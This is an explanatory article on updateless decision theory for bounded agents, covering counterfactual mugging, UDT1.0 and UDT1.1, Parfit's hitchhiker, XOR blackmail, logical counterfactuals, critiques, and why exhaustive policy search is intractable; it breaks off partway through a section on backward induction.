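# Updateless decision theory for bounded agents: choosing, keeping and improving a policy

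## Background: deciding in advance when others predict you

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent, whether a person or a computer program, identifies the rule for acting that looked best before it had observed anything, and then does what that rule prescribes for its present situation. It does this instead of asking which action looks best given everything it now knows. This usually makes no difference to what the agent does, but it matters when the environment contains a *predictor*, meaning anything whose behaviour depends on what the agent will do or would do. Examples include a lender who judges a borrower's character before handing over money and a program that has read the agent's source code.

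### Expected utility, priors and policies

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a three-in-four chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of a holiday in Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, the ticket has an expected utility of 3/4. The orthodox rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. In the examples below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility to keep the arithmetic simple.

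The agent's *prior* is the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. For a fair coin, these are one half for heads and one half for tails. *Updating* means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest before deciding. Someone who hears that a die has landed on an even number drops 1, 3 and 5, and raises the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 from one sixth to one third each. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares probability to a scale on which the weights are possible worlds and an observation removes some of them.

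An *observation history* is everything the agent has observed so far, in order, such as "clouds on Monday, rain on Tuesday". A *policy* assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every history the agent might meet, including histories that never come about. An example is "carry an umbrella if it rained yesterday, otherwise leave it at home". A policy's *prior expected utility* is its average value weighted by the prior, including branches the agent later learns it is not in.

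Usually an agent can ignore those other branches without harm. Suppose a shopkeeper tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, offers to sell a voucher worth 15 dollars for 10 dollars. Before the toss, the policy of buying on tails is worth ½ × 5 = 2.50 dollars, and the policy of not buying is worth nothing. After tails, buying is worth 5 dollars and not buying is still worth nothing. Updating doubles the value of buying but doesn't change which option is better. The same is true of any tree of choices and chance events in which the outcome of each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Peter Hammond proved a result of this kind: an agent that maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way can carry through whatever plan looked best at the start.

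### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's puzzle *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) breaks that independence between branches. Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars and gives nothing in return. On heads, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of this when Omega explains the arrangement and reports that the coin has landed tails. Should the agent pay?

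| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Prior expected utility | Expected utility after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | +100 | −10 | 45 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the prior, paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars more than refusing. Once the agent updates on tails, the heads column drops out of its calculation and paying is a plain loss of 10 dollars. With the voucher, the factor of one half cancelled. Here it does not, because the policy's entry for tails also sets the payoff on heads. (Nesov's own stakes were 100 and 10,000 dollars, which put the gain at 4,950.)

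The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose that on heads Omega rewards a payer with probability *a* and a refuser, by mistake, with probability *b*. Paying is then better on average by 50 × (*a* − *b*) − 5 dollars, which is positive when *a* − *b* exceeds one tenth. A predictor that judges people correctly 56 times in 100 is good enough.

Nesov ruled out the obvious reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot buy a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so even someone who believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot justify paying by pointing to many copies of themselves who saw heads and became richer. According to LessWrong, the discussion site where Nesov posted the puzzle, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that most people would say yes if Omega were instead a regular part of the environment and kept making such offers. But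 paying would then be an ordinary investment, so the case would no longer be puzzling.

In the comments under Nesov's post, a reader called Caspian raised a less obvious worry by inventing No-mega, who rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that No-mega's reward is also 100 dollars, and that the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to playing Omega's game. The paying policy is then worth 45 × (1 − *p*) and the refusing policy 100 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. This is better read as a reminder that the case for paying depends on the prior, although some readers took it for a refutation. An agent that considered the two characters equally likely ought to refuse, even if it chose its policy in advance.

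### Wishing for a contract

Nesov describes an easy remedy for someone who hears of the game before the toss. They can sign a contract with a third party that penalizes them for refusing Omega. If the penalty is 100 dollars, an agent that has updated on tails will pay Omega, because it would rather lose 10 dollars than 100. Without the contract it would refuse, and the game would be worth nothing to it. So before the toss, such an agent should be willing to spend up to 45 dollars just to stop itself from doing what it will later think best.

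An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its earlier self never wishes to bind its later self to act differently. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* correspondingly defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. In the example from LessWrong's *Dynamic inconsistency*, a person decides on Tuesday that if she buys whisky on Wednesday she should not drink it before the weekend, but on Wednesday she buys it and drinks it at once. Her two selves disagree about the same choice. A mere change of mind does not count. A person who does not feel like swimming on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday is not inconsistent, because on Tuesday she had no view about Wednesday.

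In the familiar cases of dynamic inconsistency, the agent's preferences change. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a more everyday case, in which people discount the future in such a way that they come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one draws near. Someone who plans to save for a pension then keeps putting it off to buy small indulgences. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent values a dollar after the toss exactly as it did before. Only its probabilities have changed, and it changed them by the textbook rule, so the conflict between its earlier and later selves comes from the updating itself.

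Nor can the agent bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Philosophers were debating in parallel whether to blame the agent or its circumstances for this. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described agents who cannot bind themselves and whom standard decision theory leads, step by step, to disaster. They still defended the standard theory, arguing that a rule is not at fault if it brings disaster only on agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) replied that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it.

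Updateless choice also resembles an older idea, *resolute choice*, whose best-known defender is Edward McClennen. A resolute agent sticks at every choice point to the strategy that looked best at the outset. The usual objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person's preferences at the moment of choice already include whatever importance she attaches to honouring her commitments, so it is hard to see what it would mean for her to choose against those preferences. An advocate of updateless choice can answer that the agent does not override its preferences, because its ranking at the moment of choice is the one it derives from its prior.

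That answer removes the incoherence, but a critic can still think the ranking is bad. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a closely related theory, Wolfgang Schwarz denies that faring better shows that a choice is rational. In his example, an agent faces two transparent boxes. One holds a thousand dollars, and the other holds a million only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand behind. Nearly everyone who takes just one box gets the million, but Schwarz argues that each of them could have had a thousand dollars more by taking both. The parallel argument about Omega would be that, although people disposed to pay do better on average, a person who has already seen tails is 10 dollars worse off for paying.

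Both sides accept every number in the table above but disagree about which column a rational agent should use. However "rational" is defined, an agent that knew of the game and could edit its own decision rule before the toss would edit the rule so that it pays. LessWrong gives this as a reason to care about dynamic consistency in artificial agents, since an inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

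### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two most common versions of expected utility theory differ in how an act can affect the probabilities used to evaluate it. In causal decision theory, the act affects the probabilities of outcomes only through what it causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In evidential decision theory, the act can also affect them by being evidence for an outcome. Agents following either theory refuse to pay once they know the coin landed tails. The causal agent refuses because paying would only cause it to lose 10 dollars. Paying is also strong evidence that Omega would have been generous on heads, but this doesn't change the evidential agent's decision because it already assigns heads a probability of zero.

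The answers change if the agent can commit earlier. In LessWrong's description, Omega predicts what the agent would do by scanning it in detail and running the scan as a simulation.

| When the agent commits itself | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, coin still hidden | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After seeing tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

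Before the scan, a causal agent commits to paying because its commitment will affect the simulation. After the scan, it can no longer causally affect the simulation, so it no longer sees a reason to commit, even though it does not yet know how the coin fell. An evidential agent remains willing to commit until it sees the coin, provided that it regards its own decision as correlated with the simulated one. This is a standard but questionable assumption of the puzzle. An updateless agent is willing to pay at every stage because, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* puts it, its decision can influence the heads branch as well as the tails branch.

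Causal and evidential agents can also end up paying if they consider that they might be the copy inside Omega's prediction. A simulated agent presumably cannot tell that it is simulated, so an agent facing Omega might give this some probability. If it is the copy, paying causes the original to receive 100 dollars when the coin lands heads.

### Origins in 2009

Updateless decision theory came out of online discussion. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's puzzle to 19 March 2009, a few weeks after Yudkowsky started LessWrong, and Wei Dai's proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to 13 August that year. Dai described an agent that chooses its own program's output without an explicit updating step; the name "updateless" came later. Both ideas had precursors. In March 2006 Dai had sent a mailing list a sketch that he later called a "proto-UDT". In May 2007 the philosopher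 Kenny Easwaran blogged about the work of Joshua Von Korff, who had arrived at much the same puzzle, with beggars and gods in ancient Greece in place of Omega.

### Logical uncertainty and bounded agents

The agent in Nesov's puzzle does not know how a coin fell. An agent can also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not yet computed. This is called *logical uncertainty*. For example, the definition of pi determines the digit in its 10^100th decimal place, but until an agent that knows the definition has done the calculation, it can hardly do better than give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. An agent can reduce logical uncertainty just by thinking, without any new observation.

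Standard probability theory has no room for this. It requires probability 1 for every logical truth, and so describes an agent that has already drawn every consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* points out an odd result: such an agent, if it knew its own source code, would already know what it was going to do. Dai did not assume an all-knowing agent of this kind. He called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem and put a placeholder in his design, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies reasonable beliefs about the consequences of each choice. (Omega could also use a far digit of pi in place of the coin, which makes the puzzle harder.)

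A *bounded agent* has limited time and memory, as any agent that could exist does. It has logical uncertainty about nearly everything, including which policy has the highest prior expected utility. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, and that there are far more ways of reacting to every possible observation than actions to choose from at a single moment. The theory therefore requires the agent to do its largest search when it knows least. People get around this by planning coarsely. A driver going to an unfamiliar city plans the route beforehand and leaves the individual steps to her later self.

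However, a bounded agent has to answer Omega before it has finished planning. When Omega asks for the 10 dollars, the agent will have examined only some policies, with rough estimates of their value, and it has to act on the best one it has found. Afterwards it should keep looking for a better one. But if it judges each proposed change by what it has observed in the meantime, it will drop the instruction to pay as soon as the coin lands tails, and lose the 45 dollars that deciding in advance was worth. A bounded agent therefore has to act well now on a policy it is still improving, and improve that policy without losing the advantage of deciding in advance.

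## How updateless decision theory scores policies instead of actions

To improve a policy, an agent needs a way to tell a better policy from a worse one. Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, UDT1.0, scores one action at a time. In February 2010, after finding a simple game that UDT1.0 could lose, he replaced it with UDT1.1, which scores whole policies.

### The 2009 procedure

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. This is a program *S* that can read its own source code, receives a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return a string *Y*. The outside world is also a program, which calls *S* as a subroutine at some point. The agent chooses how every program that calls it will run when it chooses its output.

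The agent may not know which program describes its world, so its designer gives it a list of world programs to care about. The designer also gives it a utility function over their *execution histories*, the complete records of what happens as they run. When the agent receives *X*, it does the following:

1. It takes one possible output *Y* and supposes that *S* returns *Y* on input *X*.
2. Its "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to each combination of execution histories under that supposition.
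3. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the products.
4. It repeats this for every other output and returns the one with the highest total.

The agent can't skip the second step by running a world program, because that program would call *S*, which would start the same deliberation again. The intuition also has to account for indirect effects. A predictor might use a differently written program that always gives the same answers as *S*, in which case the agent's choice of *Y* also determines that program's answer. Dai called these effects logical consequences.

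None of the four steps is an update. The agent uses the input only to identify which call it is answering, and every world program keeps its full weight in the sum. A program that never calls *S* with *X*, and does not otherwise depend on the answer, adds the same amount to every total, so the agent can ignore it. In one branch of Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the world calls *S* and collects the money. In the other, Omega's prediction routine examines what *S* would return in the first. Both branches stay in the sum, so the agent pays as long as Omega is accurate enough according to the agent's intuition.

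An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence, because its policy can give different answers for different histories. Dai's example is an urn holding five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its answer after one red ball affects the score only in runs that begin with red, and in those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability equals the true frequency, so the best answer is 4/9, which is also what updating would give.

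### Why scoring single actions is not enough

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the 2009 rule as a formula:

EU_*X*(*Y*) = Σ_*E* *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over all combinations *E* of execution histories. *U*(*E*) is the utility of a combination, and *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability the mathematical intuition assigns to it if the agent returns *Y* on input *X*. The formula specifies the agent's output for only one input, so the mathematical intuition has to estimate what the agent would return on all the others.

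That guess can go wrong. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose either 10 or 20 dollars. They then simulate which sum the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
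| 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a UDT1.0 agent sees heads, its intuition assigns some probability *q* to its choosing 20 after tails, whatever it chooses now. Taking 20 is worth 20 × *q* and taking 10 is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), so it takes 20 only if *q* is above one third. An agent with *q* at one quarter takes the 10 dollars. After tails it would reason the same way and also take 10, so it was correct to consider 20 unlikely.

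Choosing 10 on both sides is a *local optimum* because no change at a single decision point would improve it, even though another policy is worth twice as much. A game theorist would treat the agent after heads and the agent after tails as two players with identical payoffs. Both matching pairs of choices are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone, so the players can get stuck on the worse pair.

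Having the intuition treat the two choices as linked repairs UDT1.0 in the coin game, but Dai's own example shows that it does not work in general. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and lets each choose A or B. Each copy gets 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. If copy 1 believes copy 2 will match it, both options are worth nothing, and if it believes copy 2 will do the opposite, both are worth 10 dollars. Either way, it has no reason to prefer one option. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way and get nothing.

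In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed out that a builder could give the agent an intuition under which copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B. Another called this cheating, because the builder would have solved the game beforehand and written in the answer. The complaint is fair if the theory is meant to find the answer.

UDT1.1 puts the input aside until the end. In McAllister's notation, *f* is a policy and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements it:

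EU(*f*) = Σ_*E* *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest EU(*f*), then returns *f*\*(*X*) for its input *X*. In the coin game, it compares the four rows of the table and gets 20 dollars for certain. In the copying game, "1 picks A, 2 picks B" and the reverse tie for best among the four policies. The copies still break the tie in the same way, but now they settle on the same policy, and either policy sends them to different options.

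McAllister pointed out that the maximisation does not depend on any input, so an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate an expected utility again. A comment under the 2009 post had already come close to this idea, proposing that *S* should return whatever its creator would have entered for *X* in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power. Dai considered the correction straightforward only when every agent involved has the same source code and the same preferences, and he doubted that logical links alone could bring agents with different preferences to a fair outcome.

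### Two cases worked by table

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take it to the city in exchange for payment when they arrive. She cannot enforce the payment, but she is very good at telling whether someone means to pay. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the fare at 1,000 dollars, the loss from being left behind at 1,000,000, and the driver's accuracy at 99 per cent.

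| Policy on reaching the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescued, −1,000 | Left behind, −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Refuse | Left behind, −1,000,000 | Rescued, 0 | −990,000 |

In the city, causal and evidential agents would refuse to pay, because they see that paying would cost them 1,000 dollars and gain them nothing. The driver can tell, so she leaves them in the desert. An updateless agent pays. With these stakes, paying is the better policy even if the driver is less perceptive, as long as her accuracy is slightly above 50 per cent.

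Many people who would pay the driver would also take both of the transparent boxes in Schwarz's example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, because in both problems the agent receives something worth a million only if a predictor expects it to give up a thousand afterwards. They suspect that refusing to pay the driver feels different because it would betray someone who had saved the hitchhiker's life. If so, intuition is a poor guide to either case, even when it favours paying.

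In XOR blackmail, the updateless agent keeps its money. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost 10,000 dollars to deal with. Omega finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether the owner would send 100 dollars on receiving a letter. It posts the letter only if the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both, which is what "XOR" means. The letter explains the scheme.

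| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, −100 | No letter, −10,000 | −199 |
| Refuse | No letter, 0 | Letter comes, −10,000 | −100 |

An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, the house must be free of termites and it loses only 100 dollars, whereas if it refuses, the house must have termites and it loses 10,000. But paying doesn't change the probability of termites, which is 1 per cent in both rows. The policy changes only the chance of receiving a letter, which is 99 per cent for an owner who would pay and 1 per cent for an owner who would refuse.

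In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the same trap with larger sums. A trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars, and the blackmailer asks for 100 million. On average, a program that would pay loses 100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses 0.6 million.

A causal agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, so the updateless agent agrees with it there but not about the hitchhiker. Neither always paying nor never giving in works for both cases, so the agent has to compare the rows.

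Researchers have also run a calculation of this kind on a computer, in a small case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a test on Newcomb's problem, in which one box is open and holds 1 dollar, and a predictor fills a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that one. The agent's policy is a probability *p* of taking only the closed box. A predictor of accuracy *α* reads the policy and expects the agent to do so with probability *p* × (2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). If a full closed box holds *B* dollars, the policy is worth

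*B* × [*p* × (2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*).

The expected payoff rises with *p* when *B* × (2*α* − 1) is above 1 and falls when it is below 1, so the best policy is nearly always *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. The agent consistently chose the best policy at different levels of predictor accuracy. But the experimenters had told it the full payoff structure, and its whole policy was a single number. The result shows that an agent can do the calculation, but it is little evidence about richer settings.

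### What the formula leaves open

Every probability in these tables came from the story. A real agent would have to take the termite risk and the driver's accuracy from its prior, which the formula does not specify. In Dai's original design, the prior is partly a matter of preference. If the agent's concern for one world program is independent of its concern for the others, a designer can represent its preferences by giving each program its own weight and utility function. The weights then serve as probabilities. On this view, whether a prior is correct depends partly on what the agent ought to care about. Dai suggested that, by default, the agent should care about every mathematical structure. He left open the problem of translating preferences about physical things into preferences about programs.

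Besides facts, the prior also has to include how each part of the environment would respond to each policy, even policies that nobody will ever adopt. All this knowledge has to be in the prior before the agent observes anything, and the theory doesn't explain where it comes from.

The phrase "if the agent implements *f*" raises a separate difficulty. The agent is a particular program whose code and prior determine which policy it will choose. Supposing that it chooses a different one is supposing something false, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336.

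Soares and Fallenstein, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated this difficulty from the choice between actions and policies. They find *policy selection* easy to justify, because an agent that selects policies can always choose the policy of acting as if it had conditioned on its observations, while an agent that does condition on them can't always imitate one that selects policies. Their example is a researcher who can release a virus that will cost both him and a trading program 150 million dollars unless the program pays him 100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying saves the program 50 million, but a policy of refusing is better because the researcher then never releases the virus.

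They then changed one detail, so that the researcher copied the program's source code before the program had a chance to settle on a policy. A causal reasoner treats the copy's behavior as beyond its control, so it pays even if it is choosing between whole policies. It could be willing to spend up to 49 million dollars to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. To avoid paying, the agent has to suppose that its *algorithm* gives a different output wherever anyone runs it, including inside the researcher's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of supposition a *logical counterfactual*.

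*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies decision theories along the same two dimensions: whether the agent conditions on its observation before choosing, and whether it evaluates its options evidentially, causally or functionally. This gives six theories. Updateless causal and updateless evidential agents both take one box in Newcomb-like problems, but only the evidential agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Choosing a policy in advance therefore does not by itself determine what an agent does.

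Nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein examined two attempts. The first uses a graph of what depends on what, with the agent's algorithm as one node, and changes that node to see what follows. But no one knows how to construct such a graph from a detailed description of the world. A method for doing so would have to recognise a copy of the algorithm written in another language, and link the agent to an opponent who copies it only 80 per cent of the time.

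The second attempt uses an algorithm that lists outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, goes through the policies. It returns the first policy for which the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if the agent's algorithm outputs this policy, this outcome follows". In the stolen-code version of the virus story, the best outcome is not being blackmailed. The algorithm can prove that refusing leads to that outcome but cannot prove that paying does, so it refuses. The method is meant as a definition, since no program could carry out the full search.

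The algorithm can fail even as a definition. Suppose it is assessing a trivial program that always outputs "Low", where "Medium" would be better and "High" better still. It is provable in arithmetic that this program does not output "Medium". Anything follows from a false premise, so it is also a theorem that if the program outputs "Medium", the best outcome follows. The algorithm may then select "Medium" as the program's best policy. It avoids this error when assessing itself, because a proof that it would not choose some policy would cause it to choose that policy, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But it needs a proof about the outcome to choose sensibly, and in a world with chance events there may not be one.

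Yudkowsky and Soares met the same obstacle in functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would be best. (They consider single actions for simplicity, but prefer a version that considers policies.) They tried to avoid supposing anything impossible by having the agent ask, "What if I used a different decision function?" This did not help, because the predictor is predicting the function the agent really uses, so the agent still has to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory, but they regard the problem as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false, and that people have some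 ability to notice when others are predicting them.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept every consequence of it, including contradictions. If agents did the same, every option would lead to every outcome. He asks why the agent doesn't suppose something ordinary instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This seems promising for a bounded agent, which does not know which policy it will choose until it has finished calculating. But the agent would still need to know what else changes along with its choice. One of Dai's critics had made a similar point about world programs. The way the program is written may already determine the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if the program has the predictor call *S* itself, but takes both if the predictor has a separate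 copy and the agent supposes that only its own output changes.

### Acting against a known interest

Even if these gaps are filled, the main objection is that a rational agent should not pay once it knows that it has nothing to gain. Schwarz makes the point with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and someone who is extremely good at predicting people demands one dollar, once, to keep quiet. You are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again, so refusing will not deter anyone. Schwarz considers it insane to refuse, because you have already received the demand and "not being blackmailed" is no longer among your options, even though people who would refuse may seldom receive such demands.

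The prior score does not automatically favor refusing in this case. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing a million dollars, that someone who would pay receives a demand with probability *a*, and that someone who would refuse receives one by mistake with probability *b*. The policy of paying costs *a* dollars on average, and refusing costs *b* × 1,000,000 dollars. Refusing is better only if people who would refuse are blackmailed less than a millionth as often as people who would pay. Any ordinary blackmailer makes mistakes more often than that, so an updateless agent pays the dollar.

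The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case that removes this way out by making the predictor almost perfect. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb. A predictor that errs once in 10^24 cases, and is long dead, put the bomb there only if it expected the agent to take the right-hand box. Judged from the prior, the policy of taking the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb saves 100 dollars almost every time and kills the agent once in 10^24 cases. An updateless agent that sees the bomb therefore takes the left-hand box and dies, unless it considers a painful death worse than losing 10^26 dollars.

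Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory should be judged by how well its followers do, and that agents who act on the best policy do better on average. Schwarz largely grants that selfish agents who do so fare better on average in cases like blackmail, but he does not think average success is the right test. He would compare agents placed in the same situation, however the situation came about. By that standard, the person who pays the blackmailer does better than the person who refuses.

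The choice of test almost guarantees which agent wins. The agent that updates wins if the test holds the situation fixed, because this ignores the policy's influence on which situations arise. The updateless agent wins if the situation can vary with the policy. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers on all sides declare one theory superior without defining what it means to perform well. He proposes imagining that a theory is enforced across a whole population, for example through education, and asking how people would then fare. In counterfactual mugging, the result would depend on when people are taught. A population taught to pay before Omega makes its predictions would be better off by an average of 45 dollars per person, while one taught afterwards would be worse off by an average of 5 dollars.

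Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why Newcomb's problem doesn't simply reward irrationality, as a predictor would if it gave money to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They answer that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for *how* they decide, and fair if it rewards them only for what they do or would do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent gets the million if it predictably takes one box, however it makes that decision. Schwarz thinks that this definition of fairness fits their theory suspiciously well, and that a causal theorist could just as reasonably call a problem unfair if the outcome depends on box contents that the agent cannot affect. The definition excludes the alphabet case without mentioning any particular theory, but it doesn't show that rationality should be judged by the remaining problems.

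Their other argument starts from precommitment. Causal and evidential agents who knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes would both bind themselves to take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had. Both sides accept that the agents would bind themselves, but disagree about this inference. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject it and accept that a rational agent's choices can conflict over time.

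Schwarz suggests that anyone who wants an agent to resist blackmail should change what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride will accept ruin rather than pay, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks such an agent would do well in a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem practically never arises. This may be good advice about what preferences to give an agent, but the puzzle is how an agent that wants only money, like the updateless agent in the tables, should choose.

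His strangest counterexample concerns a man deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So the theory recommends having children, and he is miserable. No one predicts the man's choice. His father only used the same theory to make his own. The case therefore counts against treating everyone who reasons alike as a single decision-maker, which is part of the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals. It is not an objection to scoring policies from a prior, for which the hitchhiker's driver provides a much plainer reason.

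As a compromise, some readers propose treating updateless decision theory as advice about commitment and leaving the word "rational" to the philosophers. Everyone agrees that an agent benefits from binding itself before it meets the blackmailer. It could therefore make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that keeps this commitment will pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, without having to claim that either act is rational at the time. This suits an engineer, who has to choose a decision rule before the agent meets any of these situations. Schwarz himself accepts that it makes sense for an engineer to consider how an agent's dispositions affect the situations it will face.

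The truce assumes that the agent can keep such a commitment even when doing so leaves it worse off. Whether people can do this is an empirical question, and building machines that can is a design problem. The truce is also limited because a causal agent has a reason to commit itself only with regard to predictions that others have yet to make. The researcher who stole the source code copied it before the agent had made any commitment, and Soares and Fallenstein showed that a causal agent that is free to rewrite itself will still pay him. To refuse, it would have to honour a commitment it never had the chance to make. Deciding which commitments those are again raises the question of what it means to suppose that one had adopted a different policy.

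## Why the best policy cannot be computed in practice

UDT1.1 uses the prior to score every policy and follows the best one. The coin game and the copying game had four policies each, so the agent could compare them all in a small table. As problems get longer, the number of policies grows so quickly that no computer could list them all.

### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step, and after each action it receives one of two observations. It takes its first action before it has observed anything. By the second action it has seen one of two possible observations, and by the third, one of four possible sequences. A policy for three steps therefore needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries. Each entry can hold either action, which gives 2^7 = 128 policies. (The agent's own past actions need no entries, because an agent with a deterministic policy can work them out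 from its observations.)

| Steps | Decision points | Policies | Time to list them at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion | About 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | About 9.2 × 10^18 | About 290 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10^307 | About 3 × 10^291 years |

Each extra step squares the number of policies and then doubles it, so faster hardware hardly helps. A computer a thousand times faster could cover about ten more decision points in the same time, but going from six steps to seven adds 64.

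In general, with |*O*| possible observations, |*A*| actions and *n* steps, the number of decision points is

*N* = 1 + |*O*| + |*O*|^2 + … + |*O*|^(*n* − 1)

and the number of deterministic policies is |*A*|^*N*. This growth is *double-exponential*, because *N* is itself an exponent and grows exponentially with *n*. An exhaustive search takes |*A*|^*N* × *T*(*n*), where *T*(*n*) is the time needed to score one policy. If policies can also assign probabilities to actions, there are infinitely many of them.

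Two possible observations per step is also very few. An agent that reads one decimal digit at each step has 111 decision points over three steps, and about 2.6 × 10^33 policies even with only two actions. If there is no last step, the table is infinite. The forum thread *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* opens with the remark that solving the planning problem would take infinite computing power, so an agent must be able to start acting before solving it.

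The environment is just as hard to write down. If it can respond to the agent's whole policy, a full description has to give the probability of each next observation for each policy and history. That takes |*A*|^*N* × *N* × |*O*| numbers, which is 1,792 for three steps and about 133 billion for five. If the environment responds only to the actions the agent has taken, a full description for five steps takes 1,364 numbers.

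### Backward induction, and where it fails

When nothing in the environment reads the policy and the agent forgets nothing, the agent can find the best policy by *backward induction*, without listing the others. It works out the best action at each of the last decisions, then uses the resulting values to judge the decisions before them.

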